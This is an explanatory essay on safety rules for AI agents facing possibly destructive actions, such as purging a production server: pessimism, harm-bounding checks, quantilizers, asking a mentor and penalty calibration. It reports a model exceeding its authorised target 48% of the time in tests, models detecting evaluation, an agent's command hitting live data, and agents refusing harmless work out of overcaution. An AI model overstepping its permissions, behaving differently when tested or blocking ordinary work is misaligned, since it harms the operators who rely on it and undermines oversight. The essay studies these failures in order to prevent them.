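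In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as those that cause data loss, in realistic tests of web browsing and professional computer work. Another test gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would exceed their permissions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

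A drop from 48% to zero is large, but by the rule of three, no failures in 100 trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The company advised readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and the evidence that the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested.

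The test also measures whether a model stays within its authorised target, which doesn't require it to predict the effects of the actions it is allowed to take there. A model could pass by giving up whenever a task looks impossible, but might still delete a volume it has permission to delete without realising that the live database is on it.

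## Deciding when the predicted effect may be wrong

The maintenance agent may get its forecast for a production purge from a statistical model, an engineer's formula or a language model. Any of these can be wrong, and the agent can't tell from the log which are, but it still has to decide whether to purge. Researchers have proposed several rules for such decisions. Most have a mathematical guarantee that depends on an assumption the agent can't confirm from the log.

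| Rule | What it offers | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by the worst case | A limit on how bad the result can be | The truth is among the cases considered | The agent refuses many harmless actions |
| Copy trusted behaviour where records are scarce | Results about as good as the trusted behaviour's | Enough records wherever the agent departs from it | Small logs allow little improvement |
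| Limit how much more often the agent takes any action | Expected harm at most a fixed multiple of the trusted behaviour's | The trusted behaviour rarely causes harm | The agent never takes a good action that nobody else takes |
| Ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations | Nearly the mentor's level of safety in the long run | The agent can recognise unfamiliar situations | Many questions |
| Adjust the penalty after each loss | An average loss near a chosen target | Losses are visible, and a safe default exists | Harm comes before the adjustment |
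| Run a reversible trial | Direct evidence about the action | The trial resembles the real case | Slow or rare harms may not show up |

### Choosing by the worst case

Suppose an agent scores each action by subtracting its loss from its task reward, and waiting scores 0. A production purge earns a reward of 0.5, but its true score is −0.40, which the agent doesn't know. A pessimistic agent uses the largest loss that the data and assumptions allow. With a Lipschitz limit of $L = 0.5$, this loss is 0.20, so the agent calculates that the purge scores at least 0.30 and purges. With $L = 2$, the largest loss is 0.65 and the score could be as low as −0.15, so the agent waits.

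The decision changes at $L = 1.5$, but the bounds include the true loss only when $L$ is at least about 2.83. So a pessimistic agent can make the right choice even if its bounds are too narrow to include the true loss, as long as they include a loss above 0.5.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied pessimism to whole models of the world. Their idealised agent gives each model a probability, which it updates as it observes more. Starting with the most probable model, it adds models to a set until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across the models in this set.

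For example, suppose the agent starts with a 90% belief in the harmless world and 10% in the disaster world. The log fits both worlds equally well, so these beliefs never change. An agent that averages over them expects a loss of 0.10 and purges. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ must also consider the disaster world, so it waits. With $\beta = 0.8$, it considers only the harmless world and purges.

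The fact that made estimation impossible is what makes this agent safe. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that agrees with the true world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes can count against this model before the event. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and causing the event looks like the worst possible choice. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability that the agent never causes a given event $E$ for the first time is at least

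$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true world, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the model in which $E$ is disastrous, divided by $w(\mu)$. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even recognise it when it happens. But if $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999995 to keep the risk below 5%.

An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it can defer to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe. It defers when the mentor might achieve much more than the agent's own worst case, or when every action has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take also goes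 to zero. The agent can still do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between two permitted actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one.

These results require the true world to be among the agent's models, along with a version of it in which $E$ is disastrous. Cohen and Hutter ensured this by including every model within some computing limit, which makes the agent impossible to run except with very simple sets of models. The theorem also covers only unprecedented events. If a production archive has already been purged once in the agent's history, even by accident, the guarantee no longer covers another purge.

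### A limit on the probability of harm

A pessimistic agent has to plan with its worst case, whereas *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate check that could block another agent's actions. The paper compares this check to a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. The majority may outvote that member, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the true probability.

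Since some theories are far less plausible than others, the check considers only a credible set. A theory belongs to the set if its current probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. With $H = 1$ standing for harm, $x$ for the proposed action and its context, $\tau^*$ for the true theory and $I^\alpha$ for the credible set, the bound is

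$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau_i)$$

The bound on harm holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory. If the disaster world is true and has an initial probability of 10%, then for $\delta = 0.05$ the fraction $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. The credible set then includes both worlds, the bound on harm from a production purge is 1, and the check blocks the purge. If the designer left out the disaster world, the bound would be 0 and the purge would go ahead.

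Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a small game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times and died if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so profitable actions tended to be dangerous. With $\alpha$ near 0, the check rejected almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the check rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the check did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, so this test doesn't show that looking for the most alarming plausible theory beats averaging. The agent could also learn about one action from the rewards of others, which is much harder when an action works by a different mechanism.

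A limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. Even a check that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. If all 25 actions carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion would be about 93%.

### Copying trusted behaviour where records are scarce

An agent can avoid judging every possible world by staying close to what the operators do. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) start from the policy that produced the records, which they call the baseline (unrelated to the inaction baseline of an impact penalty). They count how often each action appears in the records for each kind of situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It can redistribute the remaining probability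 among the actions with enough records.

With a threshold of 500 records, the maintenance agent would keep purging test servers 1% of the time, because the log has only 60 such purges. It could shift the other 99% to waiting or compressing, whichever looked better. On production servers, only waiting has enough records, so the agent would compress 9% of the time, wait 91% and never purge, as the operators do.

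Laroche and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the resulting policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline. The theoretical threshold for this guarantee can be very high. *More for Less* (2023) gives it as

$$N = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\zeta$ the shortfall the company will accept, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. Even with just two states (the two kinds of server), three actions, no future rewards, $V_{\max} = 1$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is about 22,000 records for every action. No entry in the server log comes close, so the agent would copy the operators everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would need 2.2 million.

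Laroche and colleagues therefore chose the threshold by experiment. They trained policies on 100,000 randomly generated datasets, and their method outperformed the existing ones both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. They also tried a looser rule that lets the agent take a poorly recorded action less often than the baseline does, but not more often. This version did even better in their benchmarks, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) notes that it has no theoretical guarantee. The looser rule also makes more sense for avoiding side effects, because the strict rule would force the agent to keep purging 1% of test servers even if purges looked harmful.

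Human operators don't state how likely they are to take each action, so the analyst has to estimate those probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) showed that the method keeps a guarantee relative to the true baseline when the analyst estimates the baseline from the same data. For production purges, counting how often operators did them gives a probability of zero, but logistic regression always gives a small positive one, and an agent that copied that estimate would eventually purge a production server.

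### Limiting how much more often an action happens

A *quantilizer* departs further from the trusted behaviour but still limits the damage. It ranks the actions that the trusted policy might take by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of always choosing the highest-ranked action. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the risk of maximising expected reward with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash.

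If the maintenance agent ranks purging first, compressing second and waiting last, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would act as follows.

| | Operators | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Test servers: purge | 1% | 10% |
| Test servers: compress | 9% | 90% |
| Test servers: wait | 90% | 0% |
| Production servers: purge | 0% | 0% |
| Production servers: compress | 9% | 90% |
| Production servers: wait | 91% | 10% |

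No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. For any cost $C$ that is never negative, including one nobody thought to put in the reward, this gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,C(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,C(s,a)$$

In this example, the expected cost is therefore at most ten times the operators' own. *When to use quantilization* explains that it is sensible to rely on this bound because people may leave some failures out of a reward function but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

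The limit $\pi(a \mid s) \le \pi_0(a \mid s)/q$ also enforces overlap. If the operators never take an action in state $s$, the right side is zero, so the agent never takes it there either, however good its predicted effect. The limit makes the agent's policy easier to evaluate from the log too, since no importance weight can exceed 10. On test servers the effective sample is 600 records, compared with 60 for "always purge".

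However, the trusted policy has to be the right one for each situation. If the log didn't record the type of server, purging would appear to have a 0.6% probability on every server, and the quantilizer would purge 6% of all servers, including production servers. Counting only losses from purges, the operators' average loss per decision is 0.006 × 0.05 = 0.0003. The quantilizer's would be 0.06 × 0.39 = 0.023, which is 78 times as high instead of ten times.

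Over a sequence of decisions, the ratios multiply. With $q = 0.5$ at each of 20 steps, a dangerous sequence could become a million times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* applies quantilization to whole sequences instead of single decisions. It assumes the harm is unknown but limited on average under a reference policy, and shows that a computer can find the best such policy in polynomial time when the environment has a finite number of states. A commenter in Forethought's newsletter called training a large neural network as a quantilizer an open problem.

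A *chi-squared limit* restricts the average squared importance weight instead of each weight separately. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies is

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[w^2\right] - 1$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence of the agent's policy from the operators' policy is infinite if the agent takes any action the operators never take. A finite limit on it therefore also rules out production purges, which the operators never perform. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the agent's expected cost exceeds the operators' by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(C)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(C)$ is the variance of the cost under the operators' policy. The divergence also determines the effective sample size, which is about $n/(1+\chi^2)$ for $n$ samples.

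For rare drastic actions, a chi-squared limit can be much looser than a cap on each ratio. The quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a $\chi^2$ of 9 on test servers. If operators take a destructive action once in 10,000 decisions, a ratio cap of 10 lets the agent take it once in 1,000. A chi-squared limit of 9 lets the agent take it in about 3% of decisions, or 300 times as often as the operators, because an action this rare contributes little to the average.

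### Asking for help

All the rules so far can leave a good action unused because no one has recorded it. An agent that can ask a mentor can get new information without trying the action. Plaut and colleagues studied how many questions this takes. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs, which is its chance of never causing a catastrophe. It never observes the payoffs, because in the real world people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

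To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assumed *local generalization*, meaning that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible difference in safety grows in proportion to the distance between the situations. Under this assumption, they proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor never would.

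In the proof, the range of situations is divided into many narrow sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Each mistake adds only a tiny risk of catastrophe, but the risks add up. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and its guesses are wrong half the time. If the constant in the local generalization assumption is 1, the average mistake adds a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then about 11, and the chance of avoiding all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

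The result is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class of rules, roughly one that an agent could learn in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are recoverable. The class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated in any one region. (Both dimensions measure how complicated the rules in a class can be.) For such classes, Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm that asks questions in a shrinking share of rounds. Both that share and the algorithm's extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers and asks some questions at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action.

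The agent doesn't need the value of the constant in the local generalization assumption, whereas the Lipschitz bounds require someone to choose $L$. But the agent does need a good measure of distance. If a production server is 0.3 away from the nearest test server that the mentor purged, an agent with a threshold of 0.1 would ask before purging it, while one with a threshold of 0.4 would not.

The share of rounds in which the algorithm asks the mentor a question may fall slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ for $T$ rounds and $n$ features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions with one feature and 670,000 with eight, which is about two-thirds of the rounds.

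*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents a new algorithm that lowers these figures to about 32,000 and 460,000. Its main result is about agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The paper illustrates the difficulty with the problem "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

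Some earlier guarantees avoid this problem by measuring only how well an agent does from wherever it ends up, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because nothing it could do there would help. The 2025 paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and may never enter Hell. Under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks a question both go to zero, even with infinitely many states. These long-run results guarantee little about the first few thousand decisions, which may include the purge.

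The mentor in these models demonstrates an action instead of approving one, which may be safer. Cohen and Hutter noted that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never follow it themselves. For example, an operator who is asked "May I delete this volume?" could say yes without knowing that the live database is on it. If asked to solve the original storage problem, the same operator would probably have compressed some files.

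### Adjusting the penalty after losses

A company may also let experience decide how cautious the agent should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* starts with a penalty like AUP's, but adds up the differences in several overseers' scores between an action and a safe default. After each decision, it updates the penalty's coefficient by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

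where $\ell_t$ is the observed loss, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the target for the average loss, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. A loss above the target makes the agent more cautious, and a smaller one makes it less so. If the default action never causes a loss and a coefficient of $\bar\lambda$ is enough to make the agent always choose it, the average loss after step $t$ is at most

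$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It also holds when the overseers are inaccurate, although the coefficient then has to rise further.

The paper tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical acts such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers. The default was the action with the fewest violations. The table shows averages over ten 100-step runs in one of the games.

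| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed near their targets, and with a target of 15% the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty. This method works well for frequent, minor harms but poorly for severe ones, as the server example shows. A production purge earns 0.5 and has an estimated penalty of 0.2, so the agent keeps purging until the coefficient reaches 2.5. Suppose the coefficient starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the target is 0.05. Each purge causes a loss of 0.90, which raises the coefficient by 0.085, so the agent purges 30 production servers before it stops.

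Every safe decision then lowers the coefficient by 0.005, so the agent soon starts purging again, about once every 18 decisions. The average loss is 0.90 / 18 = 0.05, which equals the target. Setting the target to zero would keep the coefficient from falling, but the agent would still purge 28 servers before stopping. Only a high enough starting coefficient would prevent all of these purges, and choosing one requires the knowledge the company lacks.

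An average treats losses as if later good decisions could make up for them. If an agent destroys a company's only archive once in 10,000 decisions, the average loss is only 0.0001, even though the archive is permanently lost. The product that Plaut and colleagues use doesn't have this weakness. A 1% risk of catastrophe per decision may sound acceptable as an average, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe across 500 such decisions is less than 1%. The paper on calibration acknowledges that its method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes and recommends also monitoring individual actions.

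The guarantee still holds when feedback is delayed by up to $D$ steps, but the delay adds $D/(t+1)$ to the bound. Even so, if nobody needs the deleted files until an audit 90 nights later, the agent can purge for 90 nights before it updates on the first loss.

### Trying the action on a copy or a small scale

The company could easily remove some of the uncertainty about a purge by cloning a production server, purging the clone and seeing which files disappear. This would reveal a mechanism the engineer had missed, such as backups on the same volume as the originals, if the clone's volumes are arranged the same way. The clone also has to be separate from production. The PocketOS agent ran a command intended for a staging environment, but the command reached the live data.

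A clone can't show how much people would miss the files, because nobody works on it. To find out, the company could hide a real archive for 30 days without deleting it, and restore any file that someone asks for. The number of requests would be direct evidence of the loss from a purge, at least for needs that arise within a month, and the harm would be limited to some delay.

Rare needs are harder to detect. If customers need an archive on one day a year, a 30-day trial has about an 8% chance of including that day. Hiding the archives of 50 servers would raise the chance of at least one request to about 99% if the customers' dates were independent, but the chance would stay at about 8% if all the customers faced the same annual audit.

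The company could also purge a single production server for real. This trial is small but irreversible, so one customer loses their files if the prediction is wrong. Its result may also not hold for larger purges. Suppose each archive has a second copy on a neighbouring production server. Purging any one server then loses nothing, but purging all of them destroys every copy. During a gradual rollout, the company would detect this danger only if it checked after each step whether enough copies remained, since no customer would notice a loss until both copies of an archive were gone.

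Trials are most useful when the agent doesn't choose them alone. An agent that expects a purge to be harmless has little reason to test it first, and if it chooses which servers to test, it may choose those where it expects no requests. Those trials would have the same problem as the careful operators' records.

### When caution becomes inaction

A common objection to all these rules is that an agent can find a conceivable disaster behind almost any action and end up doing nothing. Cohen and Hutter cite some evidence for this from Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem for their check, because some simple theories may predict harm from a harmless action and still fit any amount of data. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

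Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which an agent needs for many different tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. Blocking atypical actions out of caution interferes much less with ordinary work. The operators made 4,000 decisions on production servers without purging one, so an agent that never purges a server can still do everything they did. If it also refused typical actions, such as compressing files or restarting services, it would be useless.

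Doing nothing can also be the more dangerous choice, as in the example of the car on the highway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls a result detrimental if it is worse than what would have happened had nobody deployed the agent. Without the agent, the servers' operators would still compress files and replace disks. If the company has sent them home, an idle agent could let the disks fill up, which would be worse than never having deployed it.

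Pessimism doesn't have to favour inaction if the agent applies it to every option. Suppose no operator is available and a disk is about to fill up, which would corrupt the only archive and cause a loss of 1. With $L = 2$, a purge scores −0.15 in the worst case, compared with −1 for waiting. A pessimistic agent would therefore purge, while an agent that treated waiting as safe by definition would wait and lose the archive.

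The agent may not be able to learn this from the log either. The log contains 3,640 decisions to wait on production servers, but the operators may always have made room before a disk was completely full. Waiting with a full disk would then be an untried action too, and an estimate based on the other waits would make it look harmless. Once the disk is full, the agent may have only untried actions left. A week earlier, it could have compressed some files, which operators had done 360 times on production servers, or asked an operator for a new disk.
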